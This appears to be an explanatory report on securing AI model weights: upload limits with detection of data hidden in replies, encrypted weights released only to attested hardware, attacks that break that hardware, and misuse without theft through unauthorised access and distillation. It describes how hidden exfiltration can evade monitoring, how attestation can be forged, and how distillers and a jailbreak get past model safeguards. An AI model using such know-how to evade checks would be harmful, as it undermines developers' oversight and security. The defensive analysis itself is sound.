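The researchers tested the method on four open models, using 500 prompts from real conversations. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they calculated that a thief who avoided detection could use less than 0.5 per cent of the information in the replies to carry stolen data. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of one. If the thief could compress the file 16-fold, 200 days would become about 12 or 13.

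Checking a reply takes less computing than writing it, and the trusted server needs to check only a random sample. But the method fails if the intruder also controls that server, can alter the records or can predict which replies will be checked. The false-alarm rate is also unclear, because the paper's abstract gives it as below 1 per cent and the main text as 0.01 per cent. That hundredfold difference would matter to the staff who had to investigate the alarms.

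The 2025 method rates individual tokens and leaves developers to decide when a series of suspicious ones should raise an alarm. In a follow-up study, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tried raising the alarm at the first token rated dangerous. It went off for nearly every harmless series of replies, yet missed every theft by an attacker who didn't know the seed.

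Their own method adds up evidence over many replies. It measures how often harmless replies fail the check, then raises an alarm if the failure rate stays above that level. The design keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 per cent, provided the model, its software and the mix of users' questions stay the same. In simulations with four models, it caught every attacker who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 replies, and raised no false alarms.

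An attacker who knows the seed is harder to catch, because he can hide data where harmless errors tend to occur. The new method caught such an attacker on one model, Qwen3-32B, at 0.026 bits per token. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model behind the 2025 study's headline figure, it caught no such attacker within 250 replies, even at 0.030 bits per token.

At that rate, a thief would need some 260 trillion tokens to move an uncompressed terabyte, so stealing a whole model would still be very slow. But a small secret, such as a 256-bit encryption key, would fit into about 8,500 tokens, and that key might be all a thief needed if they already had an encrypted copy of the weights.

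### Using the extra time

A developer can enforce an upload limit on its own network without waiting for a government order, and the limit can block traffic automatically. This speed matters most when many servers leak parts of the file at once. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of 10,000 servers that each send out a ten-thousandth of the file, which could finish the theft before anyone had time to intervene. Each server's traffic might look normal by itself, so the developer has to cap the total across all its servers.

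An incomplete file is probably worth far less to a thief than a whole one, so closing the connection partway through helps a lot. Staff can do this easily when the stolen data travels separately from the service. When the data is hidden in replies to customers, the surest way to stop the theft is to suspend the service, which a developer may hesitate to do on weak evidence. The developer could instead withhold suspicious replies and generate them again, or slow down the accounts and machines involved.

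A long enough delay can protect the developer even if nobody notices the theft. A model that takes a year or more to steal may be out of date by the time the thief has all of it.

### Ways round the limit

The upload limit does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. Greenblatt's design therefore includes a building with a single entrance, searches of everyone who leaves, and maintenance staff who work in groups and watch one another. These precautions would make theft harder, but they would have to work against insiders as well as burglars.

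An intruder who controls the servers can run the model there instead of copying the weights, and the answers he wants may be small enough to stay under any upload limit. Distillation, which means training another model on this model's replies, also avoids the limit because the replies leave through the normal service.

An upload limit protects only the network it is installed on, so copies of the weights held by cloud companies are a further weakness. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic's promise to resist corporate espionage teams must cover the teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic's policy required it to document how models on a partner's machines would meet its security standard, but documentation is weaker protection than controlling the machines. A developer that places its weights with several cloud companies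 needs a strict limit at each one, because a thief needs only one copy and can take it from the company with the loosest limit.

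## Encrypted weights that run only on approved hardware

Encryption makes a copy of the weights useless to anyone without the key, whereas an upload limit makes the weights slow to copy. A developer can encrypt a file on a disk with ordinary software, but protecting the weights is harder when the model runs. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design study by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), points out that inference needs full access to the decrypted weights.

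Some mathematical methods can compute on data without decrypting it, but they are far too slow for practical use. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on private AI services, cites one that generates about 0.2 tokens a second, so a 200-token reply would take nearly 17 minutes.

Confidential computing is the practical alternative. The processor decrypts the weights inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area that the machine's owner or operator should be unable to read. The operating system can't read it either, and the hardware disables the debugging tools normally used to inspect a running program.

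### From encrypted file to running model

In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a model starts in five steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the file in storage, which may belong to a cloud company.
2. A server starts a small program, the loader, inside a trusted execution environment. The hardware computes a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of the loader and the software beneath it.
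3. The hardware signs a document containing that fingerprint, which is the step known as attestation. The document also includes a newly made public key, with which anyone can encrypt a message that only this environment can read.
4. The developer's key server checks the signature and the fingerprint. If it recognises both, it encrypts the key to the weights with the environment's public key and sends it over.
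5. The loader decrypts the weights inside the protected area and runs the model there.

The protection has to extend to the GPUs. According to slides by the software company Nutanix, Nvidia's H100 blocks other devices from reading its memory, encrypts its traffic with the main processor and has its own attestation key, installed at the factory. Intel offers a service that checks the main processor's evidence and forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia, so a developer using it trusts both manufacturers. A developer can attach a GPU without these features to the main processor's protected area, but the weights then travel to the GPU unencrypted.

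Attestation proves which loader is running, but a loader with a hidden flaw would pass the check and could leak the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want the loader to be small, rarely changed and open to inspection by everyone who relies on it. Each party should also be able to compile the loader and confirm that the result matches the version in use, in case someone tampered with that version during the build.

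The location of the key server matters as much. A cloud company's key service is the most convenient choice, but an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account can change the rule on who may have the key. A key server on the developer's own machine avoids this but is hard to build well. RAND's two highest security levels effectively require a third arrangement, in which the key never leaves a trusted execution environment.

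### Withholding keys as a shutdown switch

Every new copy of the model needs a key before it can start, so a developer can use the key server as a shutdown switch. Once the key server stops issuing keys, no other machine can load the encrypted weights. This takes effect at once, even in a cloud company's data centre, and doesn't require that company's cooperation.

Withholding the decryption key does not stop copies that are already running, because they have the decrypted weights in memory. To stop a service completely, someone must also shut down its servers, which then cannot load the model again without the key. A developer could limit how long copies keep running after the key is withheld by writing a loader that erases the weights unless it receives new approval every hour. On-chip licences apply the same idea to the processor.

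For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline except when a server needs to load the weights. An intruder would then have few opportunities to request a key, but recovery would be slower if servers crashed when nobody was available to reconnect the key server.

Developers can also withdraw keys from one version of the loader and leave the others running. They should do this when they find a flaw in that version. Otherwise, an attacker can start the old version, exploit its flaw and read the weights. The old version would still pass attestation because it is unchanged from the program the developer approved.

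The developer normally operates this switch but could share control of it. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes systems the company was exploring, in which outside parties would check the code and run independent key servers. These systems are meant to give stronger assurances of confidentiality, but if a model needed keys from both the developer and a public authority, either could stop new copies from starting.

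An attacker who disabled the key server could gradually bring down a service as its machines restarted, and one who destroyed the only key would make the encrypted model permanently unusable. The developer therefore needs a backup of the key and must guard that too.

### A thief with the encrypted file

Suppose a thief copies a one-terabyte encrypted file from a cloud storage account. He needs a 256-bit key to open it, and trying every possible key at a billion billion guesses a second would take around 10^51 years.

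The thief could instead ask the key server for the key. A request from an ordinary computer would fail because the computer couldn't produce a valid attestation. But the thief might buy a server with genuine chips and run the developer's unmodified loader on it. If the key server checked only that the hardware and software were authentic, it would send him the key, and he could run the model in his own building.

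Attestation doesn't establish where a server is, so the key server must also check that the machine is on a list of approved ones. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showing that attackers can also exploit this gap to divert a user's connection from a genuine server to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion.

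If only approved hardware can get the key, the thief has a terabyte of data he can't read. He may keep it in the hope that he can steal the key later or that code-breaking will improve, an approach known as "harvest now, decrypt later". A developer that notices the theft should encrypt its own copies with a new key and destroy every copy of the old one. The thief then couldn't decrypt the stolen file even if he broke into the key server.

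But encryption also means that the secret the developer must protect is only a 32-byte key, which is too small for any practical upload limit to stop. Pattern Labs and Anthropic accept that developers may keep the encrypted file under weaker security than the decrypted weights. This seems unwise for the most dangerous models, because a thief who already has the file needs only the key to get the weights.

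### A thief with the decrypted weights

Now suppose a bribed engineer copied the same model from the training cluster before anyone encrypted it. He can run his copy on a few rented GPUs with ordinary software that never contacts the key server.

The developer discovers the theft and withdraws every key. The thief's copy keeps running, but the developer's own service can no longer start new copies, so customers lose access as machines restart. Changing the keys can't recover the stolen model, but it can protect later ones if the thief has a way into the key server.

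Confidential inference covers only one stage of a model's life. Researchers usually handle unencrypted weights during training, and a thief could steal them from a forgotten backup. According to the design study, developers can either train the model inside trusted execution environments as well, or harden the training servers and destroy the unencrypted weights as soon as the encrypted version is ready. The second option is cheaper but leaves the weights exposed throughout training.

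### From OpenAI's proposal to Anthropic's design

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (May 2024) called for this kind of protection and argued that weights are harder to protect than other valuable secrets because they are useful mainly while online. The owner of a large cryptocurrency holding can keep its keys on a disconnected device, but a company has to keep its model's weights on connected machines to serve millions of users.

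The company wanted GPUs that could prove they were authentic and keep weights encrypted until loading. It also wanted each GPU to have its own cryptographic identity, so that only processors belonging to authorised parties could decrypt a model. This safeguard is missing in the example of the thief who buys his own server.

OpenAI described the technology as "still nascent" and expected it to have vulnerabilities, as earlier versions for main processors had. In the same statement, it separately proposed research into remote "kill switches" that would isolate a data centre or wipe its data after a suspected break-in. Deleting the encryption keys would be the quickest way to wipe the data, because the encrypted weights would become unreadable and would not need to be overwritten. TechRadar's *The models are really devious* reports that OpenAI's hardware chief has also asked for kill switches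 in AI clusters, alongside secure areas in their chips.

In June 2025, Anthropic's engineers were working on a more specific design, a small loader isolated from the rest of the inference software in a virtual machine (a simulated computer on a shared server). The loader would accept only programs with a signature showing that several engineers had reviewed them. Staff could then change everything outside the loader without putting the weights at risk.

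Anthropic acknowledged that not all AI processors fully supported confidential computing, and that methods for sharing encrypted memory with them were not well established. For the time being, it would rely on its computing suppliers to protect their buildings and the software that separates virtual machines. It said the work was at an early stage and made no promise about when it would reach customers.

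Anthropic also considered adding two checks to the loader. The first is an upload limit on the servers that hold decrypted weights. The second would run the model on a request only if a safety classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests, had approved it. With this second check, the method would protect against misuse as well as theft, because an intruder who controlled the surrounding servers still couldn't get an answer to a request that the classifier had rejected.

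### Use in 2026 and the cost in speed

Confidential computing has moved from research into commercial AI services. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists Apple, Google and Meta as running versions of it, and gives about a 70 per cent chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic would launch such systems by mid-2027. The AI developer Cohere sells a service that runs models in encrypted virtual machines and uses Intel to check the attestation, according to its *Confidential Computing Primer*.

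With these services, companies mainly promise to keep users' data private. The same hardware can protect weights, but a company may run one private service and keep unencrypted copies of its models elsewhere. The blogger elsiejang1 observes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that a model is only as secure as the weakest chip and data centre its developer uses.

Nutanix notes that the H100 generation leaves the direct links between GPUs unprotected, a serious gap for large models that run across several GPUs. Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors can encrypt the traffic on these links.

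The loss of speed is now small if engineers configure the system well. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same tasks on one machine with the protection on and off. The protection slowed inference by about 1 to 3 per cent in a well-configured system, but by 30 to 40 per cent with standard software. It didn't reduce the GPUs' computing power or usable memory, or make them use more electricity.

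The delay has two main sources. Each operation that the main processor passes to the GPU adds a fixed delay, which matters less when the system handles many requests together. Encrypting traffic between GPUs adds another, which matters more when the model is spread across many of them. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so independent confirmation would be useful. For the older H100 and H200, Nutanix reports a slowdown of 0 to 7 per cent for large models in steady use, but 45 to 70 per cent for what it calls load-heavy work.

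Slower performance is no longer a good reason for a large service in steady use to leave its weights unprotected. Having to rewrite software and give up some debugging tools may be a bigger obstacle.

### Attacks on the secure hardware

Researchers have repeatedly broken trusted execution environments since 2025. Three of the attacks require a device called an interposer, which sits between the server's main processor and its memory.

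| Attack | Made public | Equipment | Systems affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 2025 | A module costing less than €50 | Intel and AMD servers with older DDR4 memory |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Second-hand laboratory equipment costing less than $1,000 | Intel and AMD servers with current DDR5 memory, and attestation of Nvidia GPUs |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Parts costing $159 | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory, with the worst effects on Intel's |

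KU Leuven, whose researchers built Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, stresses that an attacker needs only limited access to the server's motherboard. TEE.fail extended the threat to newer machines. DDRop is smaller than the TEE.fail equipment, and harder to notice because it doesn't slow the memory down. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) report in *DDRop* that an attacker can install it in minutes during a single visit and do everything else through software. The attacker must already control the server's software. The price excludes the researchers' labour.

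Servers need far more protected memory than personal computers, so manufacturers compromised by leaving out a check that the encrypted data is current. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that an older Intel system for consumer machines resisted this kind of attack because its encryption changed with each write. In the server versions, the same data in the same place is always encrypted the same way, which gives an observer clues to its contents. DDRop exploits the missing check by making the processor accept old data as current.

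These devices act on the main processor's memory, which is separate from the GPU's. But an attacker who can forge an attestation doesn't have to read the weights out of a GPU. With DDRop, the researchers made a virtual machine under their control pass as a trusted one on Intel hardware. A key server that accepted the forged attestation would send that machine the key to decrypt the weights.

TEE.fail creates a similar danger for systems that use Nvidia GPUs. The researchers told SecurityWeek that Nvidia's confidential computing relies on the main processor's protected virtual machine, so breaking that virtual machine also breaks the GPU's attestation. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) adds that TEE.fail can extract an Intel key used to certify attestations. A thief might therefore carry out the physical attack on a server he had bought, then forge attestations from his own laboratory.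 This is another reason a list of approved machines is essential.

Other attacks require no device. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that could let a malicious cloud operator read protected virtual machines on AMD servers and forge their attestations. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that it worked every time. *Mior* (2026), published in September, describes another software attack with much the same result. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, researchers used software to extract the root secret behind attestation from an older generation of AMD processors.

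### What the manufacturers replied

AMD responded to Fabricked with firmware updates, but its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said the company planned no fix for TEE.fail because its technology doesn't aim to resist physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) took the same position. Both companies repeated it after DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, which adds that a simple software patch isn't possible.

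The manufacturers can fairly say that they never promised this protection, but their position is awkward for customers who buy the technology to avoid trusting a cloud company. In most clouds, the same company runs the server's software and houses the machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, explains that the system treats whoever runs the software as a possible enemy but trusts whoever houses the machine not to tamper with it.

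A lasting repair requires changes to the processor's encryption hardware, as *TEE Anchor* notes, so existing servers will remain vulnerable. Developers depend on guards, searches and locked racks to keep interposers out until they can replace those servers. The servers also fall short of RAND's upper security levels, which call for protection against physical attack.

### Which attackers the method stops

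Encryption with controlled key release protects well against a thief who reaches only stored files, such as a criminal in a cloud account, an employee with access to backups, or someone who takes a disk. It also makes theft much harder for a hacker who controls the server's ordinary software, because he needs an unpatched flaw in the secure hardware or the loader. The discoveries of 2026 suggest that a well-funded group could find such a flaw.

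A dishonest technician is harder to stop. The equipment costs less than many phones, so protection depends almost entirely on whether he can both open a server unobserved and gain control of its software. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that someone could plant a device while the hardware is in transit, or a government could compel the operator to grant access. Guards at the data centre may not prevent either.

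Encryption can't be relied on to stop a leading state that targets a particular developer. Such a state can combine physical access with software flaws, or recruit someone authorized to change the key server's rules. Encryption may still force it into a riskier operation that leaves more evidence. Applying the SL5 draft's two-person approval to changes in the key server's rules would at least prevent an attacker from undoing the encryption with one stolen administrator account.

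## Misuse without stolen weights: the Claude Mythos intrusion and copying through outputs

Upload limits and encryption protect the file that holds a model's weights, but they do little against someone who can question the model and read its answers. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a few members of an online forum were using Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos Preview without permission. In September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of collecting millions of answers from American models to train their own.

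### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and kept it from the public because of its skill at hacking. PYMNTS's *Uninvited Users Access Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the model could find and exploit flaws "in every major operating system and every major web browser". Anthropic gave more than 40 technology firms and other institutions access through Project Glasswing so that they could test and protect their own systems. According to Tech Brew (2026), Anthropic hoped to release models of this class to the public eventually, but not Mythos Preview itself.

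The forum members gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that they had used the model regularly since. Their forum is a private channel on the chat service Discord, where people look for information about unreleased models. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access through that job. Slashdot, which quotes the Bloomberg report under the same title, adds that the group also tried search tools that security researchers commonly use. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group drew on information from a data leak at Mercor, an AI start-up.

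Anthropic confirmed it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic's Mythos AI model accessed by unauthorised users, Bloomberg News reports*. A vendor environment is a computer system a supplier uses for its work with the company. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had no evidence of access beyond this environment or of any effect on its core systems. If that is right, the intruders did not reach the weights, and an upload limit would have detected only ordinary replies.

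The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that it had access. The demonstration also means that nobody had cut the group off by then. The evidence that it did no harm is weaker. Bloomberg's anonymous source said the members had avoided hacking, but a few screenshots can't prove that. Anthropic's statement about its own systems doesn't settle the matter either, because someone can misuse a model's answers without damaging the servers that produce them. A full record of the group's requests would be much better evidence.

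A developer can end this kind of access by cancelling the contractor's login or disconnecting the supplier's environment, without interrupting its approved customers. It can also cut off some of those customers and not others. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that after the American order of June 2026, Cisco and some other early testers kept Mythos Preview while the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost it. But if the forum members had got the model to write a program to attack a widely used browser, they would still have had the program after losing the model.

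Limiting a model to selected organisations still leaves many people with access. Suppose 1,000 employees and contractors can use a restricted model, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing, lending or misusing a login in a given year. If these risks are independent, the chance that at least one person does so that year is about 63 per cent.

### How distillation works and what it copies

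The forum members wanted to use Mythos themselves, whereas a company that distils a model wants the model's answers as training material. The company sends the model, called the teacher, prompts about a skill it wants to copy, such as programming, and trains its own model, the student, on the replies. For each token in a reply, training adjusts the student's weights to make the student more likely to write that token in the same place.

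Developers routinely use this method on their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that use a competitor's model in violation of its terms of service. Anthropic, for example, doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

Besides answers, the teacher can supply grades and tasks for training. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek had Claude grade work against a set of criteria. DeepSeek could then use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from those that score well. Distillers also have the teacher write tens of thousands of tasks for such training.

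The most valuable material is the teacher model's reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes before its final answer. These steps can show how to solve a problem when the answer gives only the result, so developers try to keep the full reasoning from users. DeepSeek tried to get around this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

Distillation copies abilities only in areas where the distiller has asked the original model enough questions. The distiller also needs a reasonably capable model to start from and the chips to train it. Anthropic argues that restrictions on chip exports also limit distillation, because doing it at large scale requires advanced chips.

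The teacher's safeguards generally don't carry over to the student. Some are separate programs that screen requests to the hosted model, and the student has none unless its developer adds them. A distiller can also delete refusals from the training data. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that even harmless answers about programming may teach a student skills that are useful for hacking. A developer that blocks every request for an attack may therefore still pass on some of the ability to carry one out.

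### The joint advisory of September 2026

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published on 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The table gives the main allegations. Its information on the purpose of Z.AI's campaign comes from Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

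| Company | Period | American models | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | Reasoning, writing and legal work, for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | Programming and mathematics, for its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT-5 | Programming and customer service, for its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | Reasoning and programming, for M2 |
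| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT | Programming and multi-step tasks, for Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus | Step-by-step reasoning |

Anthropic had already published more detailed figures in February. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. The three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 700 exchanges per account. Anthropic based its attribution on internet addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

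This is fairly strong evidence of who collected the data. It is harder to establish how much the data helped, which Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats as the core question. The agencies call distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy. But even Qwen2-1.5B, the small model in the compression experiments, learned from something like ten trillion tokens, of which a few billion would be less than a tenth of one per cent. A small amount of good reasoning late in training can still improve a model considerably, so the number of tokens alone can't show how much a company owes to distillation.

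The agencies also call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it excludes the cost of distilled data. The criticism is fair if people take the figure as the full price of the model. However, DeepSeek's technical report presents it as the cost of computing for the official training run, excluding the cost of earlier research.

Some details in the advisory seem inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek collected data for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, and that R1 came out in early 2025. But they list GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the source models. They may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that Moonshot could have downloaded.

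In October 2026, Anthropic further accused Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) of trying to distil Claude while developing its model GLM-5.3. Z.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

### Suspending accounts as a shutdown switch

Suspending an account is the most precise shutdown switch for a hosted model, and it works immediately, wherever the user's computers are. It would have been enough to end the Mythos intrusion if the group depended on one contractor's login.

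Distillers prepare for suspensions by buying access from resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each account the developer closes. Anthropic found one network that managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with other customers' requests. The agencies add that the companies' systems switch automatically to another route when a developer blocks one. At 700 exchanges per account, closing one makes almost no difference, so the developer has to identify the network and close most of it together.

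The developer doesn't control every route to its model. The advisory describes requests that arrive through cloud companies and through aggregators, which sell access to many developers' models and remove information about the original user, so the developer may see only one large customer. Suspending an aggregator also cuts off all its other users, but otherwise the developer has to rely on the aggregator to find the culprit.

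A suspension cannot take back answers that a distiller has already collected, so a late response does more harm than it would in a theft of weights. A distiller who has collected half of the planned answers can train on them, whereas half of a weights file is probably of little use to a thief.

The answers are also small enough to collect quickly. At two kilobytes each, 16 million answers take up about 32 gigabytes, or 3 per cent of a one-terabyte weights file. Answers to long programming tasks would be larger, but even at ten times that size the collection would be less than a third the size of the weights file.

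Distillers can adapt quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic discovered the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so closing the accounts could still have reduced what that model learned.

Suspending accounts cannot undo distillation once the student model is trained. Anthropic says that Z.AI extracted hacking skills from leading American models for GLM-5.3. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that an American government centre judged GLM-5.3 the open-weight model most capable of cyberattacks so far. Suspending Z.AI's accounts now would not remove any of that ability, though it is uncertain how much of it came from distillation.

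Suspension works much better when a company merely passes its customers' questions to someone else's model. Anthropic found that some queries to Moonshot's Kimi models went to Claude, including one, linked to the Chinese military, about analysing surveillance footage. Moonshot would lose that service as soon as it lost access to Claude.

Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He expected developers to get better at detecting and limiting distillation. A company that relies on it would then struggle to keep up with new models, although it would keep the abilities it had already copied. Lawfare doubted that the government's plan would frighten Chinese laboratories much.

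### Identity checks and monitoring

If suspension comes too late to recover the data, developers have to make accounts harder to obtain and notice suspicious use sooner. The agencies recommend stronger identity checks. In February, Anthropic said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters exploited most often. Tighter checks burden honest applicants in those groups, who may have fewer documents than a large company or need access quickly. Identity checks would have done little to prevent the Mythos intrusion if the group used a genuine contractor's login.

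Providers monitor for behaviour that is unlikely in an ordinary customer, such as use around the clock, new subscriptions that immediately reach their usage limits, and groups of accounts with synchronised activity. The content of a single request is often not enough to identify misuse. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which looks harmless until variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. A business that runs automated tasks overnight could trigger some of the same signs.

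Distillers spread their requests across several developers, so the agencies also want developers, cloud companies and aggregators to compare what they see. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other laboratories and the authorities. Sharing information can expose a campaign that looks small to each company, but if one company wrongly suspects a customer, others may too.

### Protecting the reasoning

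Developers have recently focused on protecting the teacher model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports early evidence suggesting that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. The methods restrict how reasoning data moves between accounts and use a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract it. Anthropic also bans persistent offenders or caps their usage, and bills them for blocked queries.

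The remaining data could still be useful. If the same reduction applied to the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February, between 160,000 and 1.6 million would get through. The lower number is about how many exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek.

OpenAI reports an even larger improvement in a test where automated attackers tried to recover reasoning that a model had produced for an earlier prompt. They succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. Both companies tested their own safeguards, and real distillers may find methods that the tests didn't include. Distillers can also still train on the final answers and reasoning summaries that users see.

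Anthropic puts its classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent. If that rate applies to individual requests, a service with a billion legitimate requests a day could block up to a million of them. The company acknowledges that the defences have also cost it significant revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of traffic from malicious networks.

Safeguards against hacking can also hinder legitimate work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned before Astra's release that these safeguards might wrongly flag legitimate activity and slow or stop a task, even one unrelated to security. ChatGPT users might be able to review the flagged action, but a task that another program sent to the model would stop.

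### Altering the answers

The agencies' most contentious recommendation is to give suspected distillers outputs that are less useful for training, without telling them. A developer could limit the depth of the reasoning, vary its style or reach a correct answer by different routes, so that the student model learns a less consistent pattern. It could also send the requests to a weaker model. Secrecy matters because a distiller who suspects nothing may keep paying for poor data instead of opening another account, as it will if it knows it has been suspended. But the agencies report that the Chinese companies test the quality of the data they collect to detect such countermeasures.

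Secretly altering answers can hurt a wrongly suspected customer more than suspending the account, because a suspended customer knows what happened and can appeal. A programmer who receives weaker answers may build faulty software and never learn why. Developers should therefore secretly alter answers only when they have confirmed misuse, and tell other users when a safeguard has intervened.

Anthropic took roughly this approach to distillation when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The blogger Willison (2026) quotes its explanation that users would be able to see when safeguards against distillation took effect. But for another category of use, the company planned to reduce the model's effectiveness without telling the user. It expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

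### Securing contractors and approved users

The Mythos intrusion is a reason to control suppliers more tightly. A contractor's login should give access only to the models the job requires, work only on an approved device and expire when the job ends. The developer should also remove unreleased models from any environment that doesn't need them. Anthropic's 2024 plans for access to weights included expiring permissions and approval by a colleague, and the company could apply the same rules to the use of a restricted model. These rules would slow down contractors, who might have to wait for permission whenever their task changed.

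Developers can't solve the problem simply by approving fewer people. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many security specialists find leading models often refuse their requests. OpenAI responded by offering vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions. This helps people who protect hospitals or banks, but each new approved user adds a login that an intruder could exploit to reach the less restricted model.

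## The 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw the newly released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all customers, including the Americans whom the order did not cover.

### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations in Project Glasswing.

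The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak (a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards) that made Fable 5 identify flaws in software. An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Scoop*, 2026). According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused.

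At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg article, quotes its terms. Anthropic needed a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to either model, anywhere in the world, and risked civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. This included foreign nationals inside the United States, even Anthropic employees, but not permanent residents.

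American customers could legally have kept their access, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone late that evening (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

Anthropic's staff withdrew the models less than seven hours after the letter arrived. The government had no technical means of switching them off itself and relied on the threat of prosecution. A developer that refused, or one outside American jurisdiction, could have kept its models running for longer.

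### How the restrictions ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models.

| Group | From 12 June | From 26 June | From 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 customers | No access | No access | Access restored worldwide, with some cloud platforms following later |
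| Approved American organisations using Mythos 5 | No access | Anthropic began restoring access | Access continued |
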